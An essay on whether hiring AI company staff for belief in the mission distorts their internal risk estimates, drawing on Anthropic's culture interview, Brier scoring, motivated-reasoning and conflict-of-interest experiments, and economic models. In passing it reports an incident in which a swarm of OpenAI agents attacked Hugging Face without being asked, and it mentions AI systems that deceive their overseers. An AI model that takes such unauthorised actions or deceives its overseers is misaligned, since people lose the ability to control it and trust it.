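# Mission-driven hiring and the calibration of internal risk judgments

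## What mission-driven hiring is, and what makes a risk judgment calibrated

Mission-driven hiring is the practice of choosing staff for their belief in an organization's stated purpose as well as for their skill. Charities, armies, space agencies and start-ups all do it to some degree. It creates a difficulty when the organization's work is dangerous, because the same staff usually make the internal risk judgment, which is the organization's own estimate of how likely its system is to cause serious harm or to have a dangerous ability. Companies that build advanced AI are a prominent example. Few outsiders know these systems as well as the people who build them, so governments and the public rely heavily on the builders' conclusions.

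People disagree about whether belief in the mission makes such conclusions more or less accurate, and few studies test this directly. Most of the relevant research examines related factors, such as shared goals, loyalty to an employer or a financial stake.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, puts every candidate through a "culture interview", according to Axios' *Scoop* of August 2026. One applicant said the interviewer described a future in which Anthropic gives up on AI because of safety worries and its stock falls to zero, then asked for the applicant's reaction. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue. A former employee said the accounts differ because interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced. On Blind,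 an anonymous workplace site, one person wrote that they had answered honestly that a stock price of zero would not make them happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer."

Failing this round all but ends a candidacy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek feature. The interview tests more than enthusiasm. The same summary reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company itself, and a reporter on Bloomberg television likewise described a screen for people who "push back".

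It is unclear when the stock question was introduced. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind place it in 2025. Some screening for commitment is certainly older. Ivan Vendrov, who joined in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He agreed, though he could not quite tell whether the job depended on it.

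The money became real when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that at the offer price, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million. That figure is a mean, and a few hundred very large holdings pull it up. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of true believers, "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).

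Large rewards also give people a reason to rehearse. Bloomberg reported that applicants who buy private coaching spend an average of $4,600 on it and get lists of likely questions or mock interviews. According to The Decoder, some of the coaches are current OpenAI and Anthropic employees working anonymously. A candidate who knows the stock question is coming can prepare a thoughtful, slightly pained answer. The screen may therefore select for skill at performing belief as well as for belief, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it selects for each.

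The website The State of AI cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens that compared interview formats. Structured interviews, which use the same questions and rating scale for everyone, had a validity of 0.42 for predicting job performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. These figures don't measure how well either format detects sincerity, and candidates are presumably easier to coach for a fixed list of questions.

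Hiring is also only one way to get a like-minded staff. Applicants choose the company too, and Amodei says that many of his recruits came because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Employees' beliefs also keep forming after they join. A Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) credits Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks with establishing a "constellation of beliefs" inside the company. If Anthropic's employees agree about risk, an outsider cannot tell from the agreement alone whether the interview, the applicants' own choices or the talks produced it.

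### What "mission" can mean

*Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page, describes the company's mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions." The mission combines at least three beliefs: that the technology is dangerous, that the work is worth doing anyway, and that this company in particular should be doing it. Because a person can hold any one of these without the others, appealing to the mission settles fewer arguments than it would if the mission were a single belief.

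In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI brings serious risks. He calls stopping its development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits and the prospect of authoritarian states building it first. He also holds that a company that operates the way Anthropic intends to can leave the world at less risk from AI than if the company did not exist.

These beliefs push risk estimates in different directions. Someone who took the job out of fear of AI will, if anything, tend to put the chance of disaster high. Someone who believes the work is worth doing has a reason to hope the risk is low, though that belief doesn't imply any particular estimate. It can also lead the person to accept more risk without changing their estimate. Two engineers may agree that a release carries a 2% chance of serious harm and still disagree about whether to go ahead, in which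 case they disagree about values rather than accuracy.

The belief that this company should be the builder has a subtler effect. It can lead people to stop asking how dangerous their model is and ask instead whether it is less dangerous than the one a rival would release in its place. They can be confident that it is less dangerous than the rival's even when the danger it poses is alarming. Anyone who makes this substitution will report more comfort than the evidence about the model supports.

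Knowing that an employer "hires for mission" is therefore not very informative unless one also knows which belief it selects for. The stock question seems meant to test whether a candidate would give up money for safety. A candidate could pass it sincerely while putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, or at 50%. In practice, the beliefs don't always occur together either. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said that everyone was there out of worry about "x-risk" (existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was "really cool", and an awkward pause followed. The company had only about forty people in its office when Vendrov started, and even they had not all joined for the same reason, though he warns that he is writing from memory about a short time in a junior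 role.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, it would stop. Whether Anthropic continues therefore depends on an internal risk judgment made by people who have joined the company.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely should occur. Because an event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen, a single forecast can almost never be shown to be miscalibrated, and judging calibration requires many forecasts.

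The usual way to score a batch of probability judgments is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and higher is worse.

Suppose a safety team gives a 10% chance to each of twenty events, such as outside testers breaking a given safeguard within a month, and six of the twenty happen. Each of the six has a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the other fourteen has a squared error of (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 5.00, so the mean is 0.25. If the team had said 30% each time, the six would have added 0.49 each and the other fourteen 0.09 each, for a total of 4.20 and a mean of 0.21. Saying 50% each time would have given a mean of 0.25, the same as saying 10%.

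Miscalibration accounts for the gap between 0.25 and 0.21, which equals the square of the difference between the stated 10% and the actual 30%. The remaining 0.21 comes from not knowing which safeguards will fail. A team that says 30% for all twenty events is calibrated but still lacks this knowledge. Suppose a better-informed team had put ten of the events at 60% and ten at zero, and all six failures fell in the first group. That team would also be calibrated, but its score would be 0.12. Accuracy therefore depends on both calibration and the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones, and mission-driven hiring could in principle improve one and damage the other.

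The score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. If the true probability is 30%, an estimate of 10% gets the same penalty as an estimate of 50%. But for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system, underestimating the risk leads to harm, while overestimating it leads to needless delay.

### Why nobody can score estimates of catastrophe

All of this requires events that happen often enough to count, and catastrophes don't. A company that has released thirty models without a disaster could still be running a substantial risk. If the true chance of disaster were 5% per release, a clean run of thirty would occur about 21% of the time. Even at 10% per release, it would occur about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042).

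Statisticians summarize such cases with the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which n trials without the event would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. For thirty clean releases, the bound is 10% per release (the exact figure is 9.5%). The company would need about 300 clean releases to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that every release carries the same risk. New models are more capable than old ones, so past safe releases are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

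The Brier score makes the problem worse. Over those thirty clean releases, a company that said 1% each time scores 0.0001, and one that said 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the small difference favors the more complacent company, whether or not its estimate was right.

Researchers therefore have to use substitutes such as near misses, which are useful because they are far more common than disasters. The main example in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is an incident from earlier in the year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but argues that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. However, someone has to judge what worse outcome, if any, a near miss could have led to. A reader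 with other commitments could take the same incident as evidence that such failures stay small.

Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do have the advantage that they can be checked on a set date. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met on October 6. The forecast was checkable and correct, but nobody can score it because "moderate confidence" is not a number, and the company was forecasting its own success at a task it controlled.

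A larger test will come by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, against 39% of US adults. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. One group will then look better informed about the speed of progress, but a person can be right about that and wrong about danger.

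Later revisions can also help show whether a risk judgment was calibrated. Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them, and that it has now become necessary. Such a change may mean that the earlier judgment was poor, or that circumstances changed and the judgment was rightly updated. Other revisions are made for reasons that don't bear on how likely harm is. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* that the company cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation.

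That leaves external review, in which an outside body that has seen the evidence assesses the company's judgment. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and by November they had begun work. Reviewers can catch a bad argument or a missing test, but like the company, they cannot observe the true rate of catastrophe, so they provide an informed second opinion.

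### Belief, speech and publication

An "internal risk judgment" may refer to what employees believe, what they tell colleagues and managers, or what the company publishes. AI companies publish their judgments chiefly in system cards and risk reports, which describe how their models were tested and what dangers they pose. The three kinds of judgment can differ, and hiring most directly affects what employees believe.

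Vendrov recalls in his memoir that within weeks of joining Anthropic, he doubted that its approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, would hold up as models grew. By his account, the leadership was "very responsive to criticism" and nobody told him to keep quiet. But his colleagues were brilliant and he distrusted his own fondness for grand theories. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. One junior employee's recollection cannot show how common this was, but it does show that employees may withhold doubts even when leaders are open to criticism.

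A company can deliberately filter what its staff say internally before publishing it. Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he is "entirely unfiltered" with his staff, which he thinks he can be because "we try to hire people that we trust", and he contrasted this with the "defensive communication" that is often necessary in public. His remark suggests that if mission-driven hiring makes frank talk easier inside a company, outsiders who see only the published version may get little of the benefit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the remark in a piece about company culture, however, and it isn't an admission that Anthropic shades its risk documents.

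Companies know that their word may not be enough. In a *Public Benefit Report* that measures the company against its charter, Anthropic (2026) claims significant progress. Its president, Daniela Amodei, adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith," but the assessment is still largely the company's own.

### Three views

Critics of mission-driven hiring argue that people chosen for their faith in a project will underrate its dangers, agree with one another too easily and hesitate to raise concerns that might stop the work. Defenders reply that people who care more about the purpose than the pay look harder for danger and will speak up even when it hurts them. Others think both sides overrate who gets hired, and that accurate risk judgments depend mainly on rules, on who can halt a release and on whether outsiders can check the reasoning. Karpf (2026) takes a view close to this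 third one in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

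## The case that mission-driven hiring makes a company underrate its own risks

Critics of mission-driven hiring argue that it attracts and selects people who already believe in the company's work. These people share so many assumptions that they agree quickly, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. They also want the work to be safe, so they read unclear evidence hopefully. Anyone who still has doubts tends to keep quiet or quit, and the staff who remain are more alike. The company ends up publishing a low estimate of risk that everyone involved sincerely believes.

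The essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* applies parts of this argument to AI companies. It claims that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic researchers, and that working long hours with people on the same corporate payroll harms people's judgment about safety. The essay is a critic's opinion, and its point about the payroll would also apply to staff with no ideals.

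The argument depends above all on employees' wish for the work to be safe. Psychologists call the effect of such a wish motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to favor the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Agreement and silence can also make a group overconfident, but they don't determine whether it underrates or overrates the danger, since a staff of like-minded pessimists would overrate it.

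### How a wanted conclusion steers reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes between wanting to get the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting to reach a particular answer. People who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, rather than simply deciding to believe it. They search their memory for support, but their preference biases the search, so they recall only some of the relevant facts and rules they know. Because they did look for evidence, the result feels fair to them. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows from earlier researchers.

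In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own past behavior. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behavior, and recalled it faster. But the facts still limited what people could believe about themselves. In a related experiment, extraverts who were told that introversion was beneficial rated themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still much more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves.

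Motivated reasoning is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. Kunda cites work showing that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on clear ones, and that this tendency shrinks when researchers supply a specific definition. Staff at an AI company would find it hard to explain away a clear test failure, but they could much more easily convince themselves that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because no track record can settle that question.

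Small biases can also add up. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and then sees four independent test results, each twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double four times, reaching 16 to 9, or 64%. A hopeful reviewer finds a plausible reason to treat each result as only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous. The odds then reach about 5 to 9, or 36%. A colleague who checked any one of the four interpretations might see nothing wrong with it.

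One objection is that safety researchers also want to be right, and Kunda reports good evidence that wanting to be right helps. People who expected to have to justify their judgments reasoned more carefully and, in one study, were less overconfident. But telling people they would have to justify themselves reduced bias only if they heard it before they saw the evidence.

People can also have both aims at once. In a 1976 study, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They gave that person more attention, remembered more about them, and liked them better. Kunda attributes the closer attention to the wish for accuracy and the bias to the wish for a pleasant date. A safety team could likewise study its own model more closely than anyone else does and still judge it too favorably.

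Expertise does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies the subject, explains that wishes can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

### Partisans who were paid to be neutral

Kunda's examples mostly concern people's beliefs about themselves. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied a task closer to judging risk, because they asked people who had taken a side to estimate something a third party could check.

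In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors each read five difficult accounting cases. Half were told that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors had reason to be on guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

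The next experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients on the value of a company called E-Settle. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

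The researchers also varied the agents' financial incentives. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. These incentives made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee leaned toward their client. This suggests taking a side was enough to bias people. But with only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

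In a third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the bias appeared again. Agents could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts'. Of all agents, 57% took the bet, though only 25% had come that close. The bet paid double, so agents did not need much confidence to take it. More worryingly, their choices matched their actual accuracy little better than chance.

These experiments concern loyalty to a client and, to a lesser extent, money, and none of the participants had been hired for their beliefs. The bonus for accuracy was small, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that participants may only have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said in public. The same motive could affect a company researcher who helps write the argument for releasing a model and then estimates how dangerous the release would be.

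### Why a mission may bias people more than money

Moore and colleagues suggest that the payment schemes mattered so little because someone who argues a case for money has a ready excuse and does not have to believe it. Without that excuse, someone who argues out of loyalty may resolve the discomfort by coming to believe what they said. The experiments did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people should find it easier to notice when money is influencing them than when a cause is. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't see how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

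Kunda's review makes the argument more precise. Decades of experiments had shown that people who say or do something contrary to their views often change those views to match. By 1990, most researchers thought this happened only when people had freely chosen an action with foreseeable bad consequences. Such a choice threatens their picture of themselves as decent and intelligent.

An engineer who joins an AI company to protect the world from AI has freely chosen to help build something they know could do great harm. If the company's success is supposed to make the world safer, evidence against its product is also evidence against the engineer's moral choice. A contractor who took the job for the salary can accept the same evidence more calmly, since it only shows that the employer has a problem. The engineer may also think that a delay would give a less careful rival the lead, so a worrying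 test result seems to threaten safety as well as revenue.

Pledges to charity, like the one an Anthropic recruiter asked Vendrov to make, can make the two motives hard to tell apart. Someone who plans to give away most of a fortune may not feel that a higher share price serves their own interests, and so may not guard against its influence.

Kunda also mentions a finding that supports the other side. When experimenters gave people another way to feel good about themselves, the change in attitude disappeared. A company whose staff win respect for finding dangers in its models might offer employees who believe in its mission a similar alternative.

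Critics also have difficulty saying what a believer wants to be true, because many people at AI companies say openly that the technology is dangerous. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. They spent the night wondering how to alert others. He now calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a statement by staff of the major Western AI companies that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies. People who simply wanted to believe that AI is safe would not say such things.

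But these warnings are mainly about the technology as a whole. A believer can think that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own company's next model is fine. The two beliefs even support each other, because a dangerous technology makes a careful company necessary. So the critics should claim only that believers underrate the risks of their own employer's systems, whatever they think of AI in general. Researchers could test this by asking staff at several companies to estimate the probability of the same failure in their own models and in their rivals', then comparing the answers with what happened.

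### Moral licensing

Some critics also worry that working for a good cause makes people behave worse. Moral licensing is the tendency to allow oneself a lapse after doing something good. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested it in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers who transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance. As Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* explains, they could cheat by keeping the advance and leaving, or by marking a document as illegible and collecting the full fee. 24% more workers shirked when the employer presented itself as socially responsible.

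Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the study, in which the employer promised to donate to UNICEF's education programs. Cheating was most common when the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf. By analogy, someone who feels they have already done their part by joining the responsible company might let themselves skip a tedious safety check.

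The analogy is weak because List and Momeni studied how an employer's message affected petty cheating, not how hiring affects estimates of risk. List told Mic that online workers looking for extra cash may differ from the full-time staff of a socially responsible firm. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite tendency among full-time US workers, who expressed less intention to lie to an employer that did good. Chicago Booth also reports that Sam Yam and three co-researchers found that helping colleagues made employees feel entitled to misbehave only when outside pressure had strongly motivated the help. If that pattern holds in mission-driven companies, sincere believers should be less prone to moral licensing than people who are going along with the culture.

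The experiment closest to mission-driven hiring also gives the critics little support. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and List set up a real data-entry firm and told some job seekers that the work would benefit underprivileged children. According to Chicago Booth, this made 26% more people interested in the job, and those who took it worked faster and for longer hours. The applicants selected themselves. The researchers measured the workers' output but didn't ask them whether the firm was doing any harm, which is the kind of question the critics expect believers to get wrong.

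### One insider's list of distortions

A researcher at OpenAI has posted a list of ways in which, the researcher argues, AI companies badly distort safety research. According to the list, staff have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or goes into a product, but little incentive to think about how a method that works today might fail on much more powerful systems. They also come to see it as good in itself that their company moves faster and wins, a problem the researcher considers especially bad at Anthropic.

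Other items on the list are habits of thought. Staff trust what they can see more than abstract arguments. They prefer small improvements to something large over more ambitious projects, and they overrate what insiders know while dismissing work done elsewhere. As evidence, the researcher says typical employees often underpredict both the progress of AI capabilities and the appearance of frightening alignment failures. Someone could check this claim about calibration, but the post gives no figures.

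Another participant in the discussion suggested that employees may call a released model very well aligned because they have seen unreleased ones that behave much worse. Someone also quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, who said that officials with secret clearances stop learning from people without them, because they keep asking themselves what those people would think if they knew the secrets.

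The main reply was that outsiders are biased too. People who discuss AI risk on forums can also reward one another for a shared view, in their case a gloomy one. One commenter feared that the two sides would just trade accusations, since nobody has the ground truth to settle the matter, but still guessed that the companies are worse. The OpenAI researcher accepted that outsiders have biases, roughly in the opposite direction, and recommended spending time in both settings and correcting for the biases of each. The commenter objected that being halfway between two camps doesn't make a position more accurate, and that anyone can look moderate by choosing which camps to stand between.

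Others asked for concrete examples. One person said that insiders whose thinking was distorted wouldn't know it, which is true but makes the accusation hard to refute. An employee's denial neither rules out bias nor proves it.

The claim about underprediction also supports the critics' argument less than it first seems to. Wanting the work to be safe would explain why staff fail to foresee alignment failures, but it less easily explains why people who joined a company because they expected AI to transform the world would underestimate its progress. If they do, both errors may have a more ordinary cause, such as a tendency to expect next year to resemble this one. Another participant said that many people outside the companies also underpredict capabilities. A company whose staff underestimate what its models can do will probably underrate the risks too, but its hiring may not be the cause.

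### What would hold equally for staff hired for pay

Much of the critics' case would also apply to a company that hired only for skill and salary. In the experiments, auditors and agents favored their own side without any mission, and the agents did so within a single session. Secrecy, product deadlines, rewards for shipping and stock affect every employee. One new Anthropic employee publicly weighed whether to refuse the company's equity, then accepted it for the time being, partly because it could fund donations, while conceding that it could bias safety evaluations. The employee pointed out that a cash salary also gives people a reason to avoid causing trouble.

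People hired for pay may be more biased than people hired for a mission. Carnegie Mellon University describes research on how professionals judge conflict-of-interest rules for their own field, in which physicians showed motivated bias and financial planners showed a stronger form of it. If a calling distorted people's judgment of their own conduct more than a commercial job does, we would expect physicians to show the stronger bias. The two professions differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence, but it does count against the idea that money biases people less than a calling does.

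Mission-driven hiring could add a personal stake that employees can't escape by resigning. An employee who came for the money can earn it elsewhere and leave without admitting a moral error, but one who came for the cause may have to conclude that years of work made the world more dangerous. Hiring by belief could also give many employees this same stake at once. Their errors would then lean in the same direction, so asking more of them for an opinion would not correct the risk estimate.

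A version of the E-Settle experiment could test whether believing in a cause biases people's private estimates. It would recruit some agents who believe in a client's cause and others who don't, pay them all for accuracy, and compare their estimates. At a company like Anthropic, it would be hard to separate the effect of belief from that of financial interest by observation alone, because the employees who believe in the mission also own company stock.

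## The case that shared commitment makes a company more alert to danger

Defenders of mission-driven hiring argue that the personal stake belief gives employees can improve their risk judgments. Someone who joins an AI company because the technology frightens them has a reason to look for failures. They have often read for years about how an AI system might deceive its overseers or help someone build a weapon, so they know what to test for. They also care more about avoiding a disaster than about the share price, and will accept a delay or less money if the tests go badly. On this view, a company that turned such people away would miss dangers because too few of its staff were looking for them.

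### What Amodei wants from a shared mission

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei said in a February 2026 interview that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. Amodei wants employees to trust that their colleagues are "working for the right reason", and he said that employees at some other AI companies, which he did not name, work against one another. He says he speaks frankly to the staff to earn a reputation for telling them the truth and acknowledging problems.

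These reasons have more to do with unity and candor than with vigilance. To connect them to vigilance, defenders have to add that people who trust one another's motives share bad news sooner, because they don't expect colleagues to use it against them. That is plausible, but trust can also make people check less. An employee who is sure a colleague shares their concern about safety may see little need to review that colleague's tests.

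### A recruit who expects the worst

Few people fit the defenders' description better than Joe Carlsmith. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, much of it studying how AI might cause a catastrophe. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explains his reasons for the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

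Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks a leading AI company can do useful things that few others can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and because the situation looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic.

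Carlsmith is a clear exception to the critics' claim that believers underrate their own employer's risks. But he wrote the post before he started work at Anthropic, so it is evidence about whom the company can attract, not about what those people believe a year later. He also has the impression that he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there.

He concedes much of the critics' case. He warns that an AI company may be an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable", absorbing the views around them. He has also heard that Anthropic's culture suffers from groupthink and from overconfidence about how far it will put safety first, which he found hard to assess from outside. He plans to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, and he can compare his later views with his earlier public writings. But he won't promise never to move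 toward his colleagues' views, since they might be right. If his estimate of the danger falls, it will be hard for anyone, including him, to tell whether he has learned something or just absorbed his colleagues' views.

Carlsmith, the new employee, considered refusing Anthropic's equity but accepted it for the time being. His reasons included donating, helping his family, and being free to choose his next job. He acknowledged that staff with influence could lose a lot of money over a decision like dropping out of the AI race. Another Anthropic employee replied that equity had very little influence compared with friends and colleagues, and could not recall ever thinking about equity when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The E-Settle experiment supports this objection, since its agents noticed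 only a small part of their own bias.

Defenders of mission-driven hiring also claim that employees who believe in the mission will accept delay and lost income. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any argument for the company that depends on it doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. So even a recruit who would apparently welcome such a decision doubts that a company full of well-meaning people would make it.

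### Hiring whom instead?

The case for a company hiring people who believe in its mission depends on who it would hire instead. Vojta Kovařík's post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* prompted a discussion of this question. Kovařík argues that a company following only its financial interests would treat bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad. It could therefore accept a significant risk of extinction even if nearly all its employees would prefer otherwise, for example by selectively hiring people with biased beliefs.

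In the comments, an OpenAI employee wrote that most colleagues see their work as just a job and are neither villains nor believers. They care about their pay, their families and whether their coworkers are pleasant, and they have no strong view about where the work is leading, much as the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion on delivery drones. People who are very worried about AI often refuse to join OpenAI, and those who do join often become stressed and leave. The company had also roughly doubled in size every year, which made it very hard to maintain a common outlook.

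Someone replied that this indifference wasn't natural at OpenAI. If people with strong views on safety stay away or leave because they feel sidelined, the company has in effect selected against them. The employee's description is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, the realistic alternative to a believer is often someone who rarely thinks about catastrophe.

An employee who doesn't care about the mission can take a bad test result more calmly, as the critics point out, but also has less reason to look for one. When a test has a clear procedure and pass mark, that employee, if competent, may run it just as well as a committed one. The committed employee's advantage should be greater when the test hasn't been written yet and someone has to imagine how the system could fail.

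A third possibility is a skilled person who fears AI but has no particular faith in the company. Such a person would seem ideal for judging its risks, but is also the most likely to turn the job down. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that employees at many AI companies believe their own employer would use power better than whoever replaced it, though they cannot all be right.

### What economists expect from motivated staff

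*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries. A project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, e, which costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and earns the worker a bonus, b. A worker who believes in the mission also gets personal satisfaction, θ, from success.

The worker maximizes e(b + θ) − e²/2 and so chooses e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b if the project succeeds, so its expected gain before paying the fixed wage is (π − b)(b + θ). That gain is largest when b = (π − θ)/2, as long as π is at least θ and the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

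Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer whose satisfaction is worth 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus, getting 0.2 and succeeding 40% of the time.

This matters for risk work because a company can hardly set a bonus for preventing a catastrophe that never happens, so it needs people who want to prevent one anyway. But employees who believe in the mission put their extra effort into whatever they find satisfying. That may be finding flaws, but it may also be seeing the careful company stay ahead of its rivals, in which case they will work harder on the next release.

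Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching staff to a mission can make an organization conservative. With the best bonus, the employer's expected gain before the wage is (π + θ)²/4, which depends on the worker's satisfaction (θ) as well as the employer's own payoff (π). If a reform raised π from 0.6 to 0.65 but lowered θ from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected gain would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14. The employer would reject the reform, although a purely commercial firm would adopt it. In an AI company, this resistance to change could protect safeguards that the staff care about. It could also make a pause harder, because people who came to build AI carefully may lose motivation if their employer tells them to stop.

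Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, examines when an employer should want its staff to be biased, a problem closer to risk judgment. A 2004 draft of the paper sets out a model in which an official decides whether a client should get some treatment or benefit. Officials decide more accurately when they work harder, and they work harder when they care about the effect on the client. Sympathy therefore helps when the client wants an accurate decision. A heart patient wants surgery only if it is necessary, so a doctor who cares about patients will take more trouble over the diagnosis. A tax cheat, by contrast, wants the inspector to be badly informed, so the tax office does better with inspectors who are hostile to the people they investigate.

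Complaints strengthen the case for officials who are hostile to clients. Clients protest when an official wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when the official wrongly grants it, so supervisors correct more of the wrongful refusals.

Prendergast writes about public officials, but a team that wants to release an AI model is in a similar position to a client seeking an official's approval. Suppose the team values a release equally whether the model is safe or dangerous, and half of all models are dangerous. Managers reverse 60% of wrongful refusals, because the team complains, but only 20% of wrongful approvals. With a more accurate safety reviewer, the team would avoid the 40% of wrongful refusals that stand but lose the 80% of wrongful approvals that stand. On balance the team gains from a careless reviewer, so a reviewer who sympathizes with the team has little reason to investigate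 carefully. By this logic the company should pick reviewers who are suspicious of releases, which favors people who fear the technology over people who love the company.

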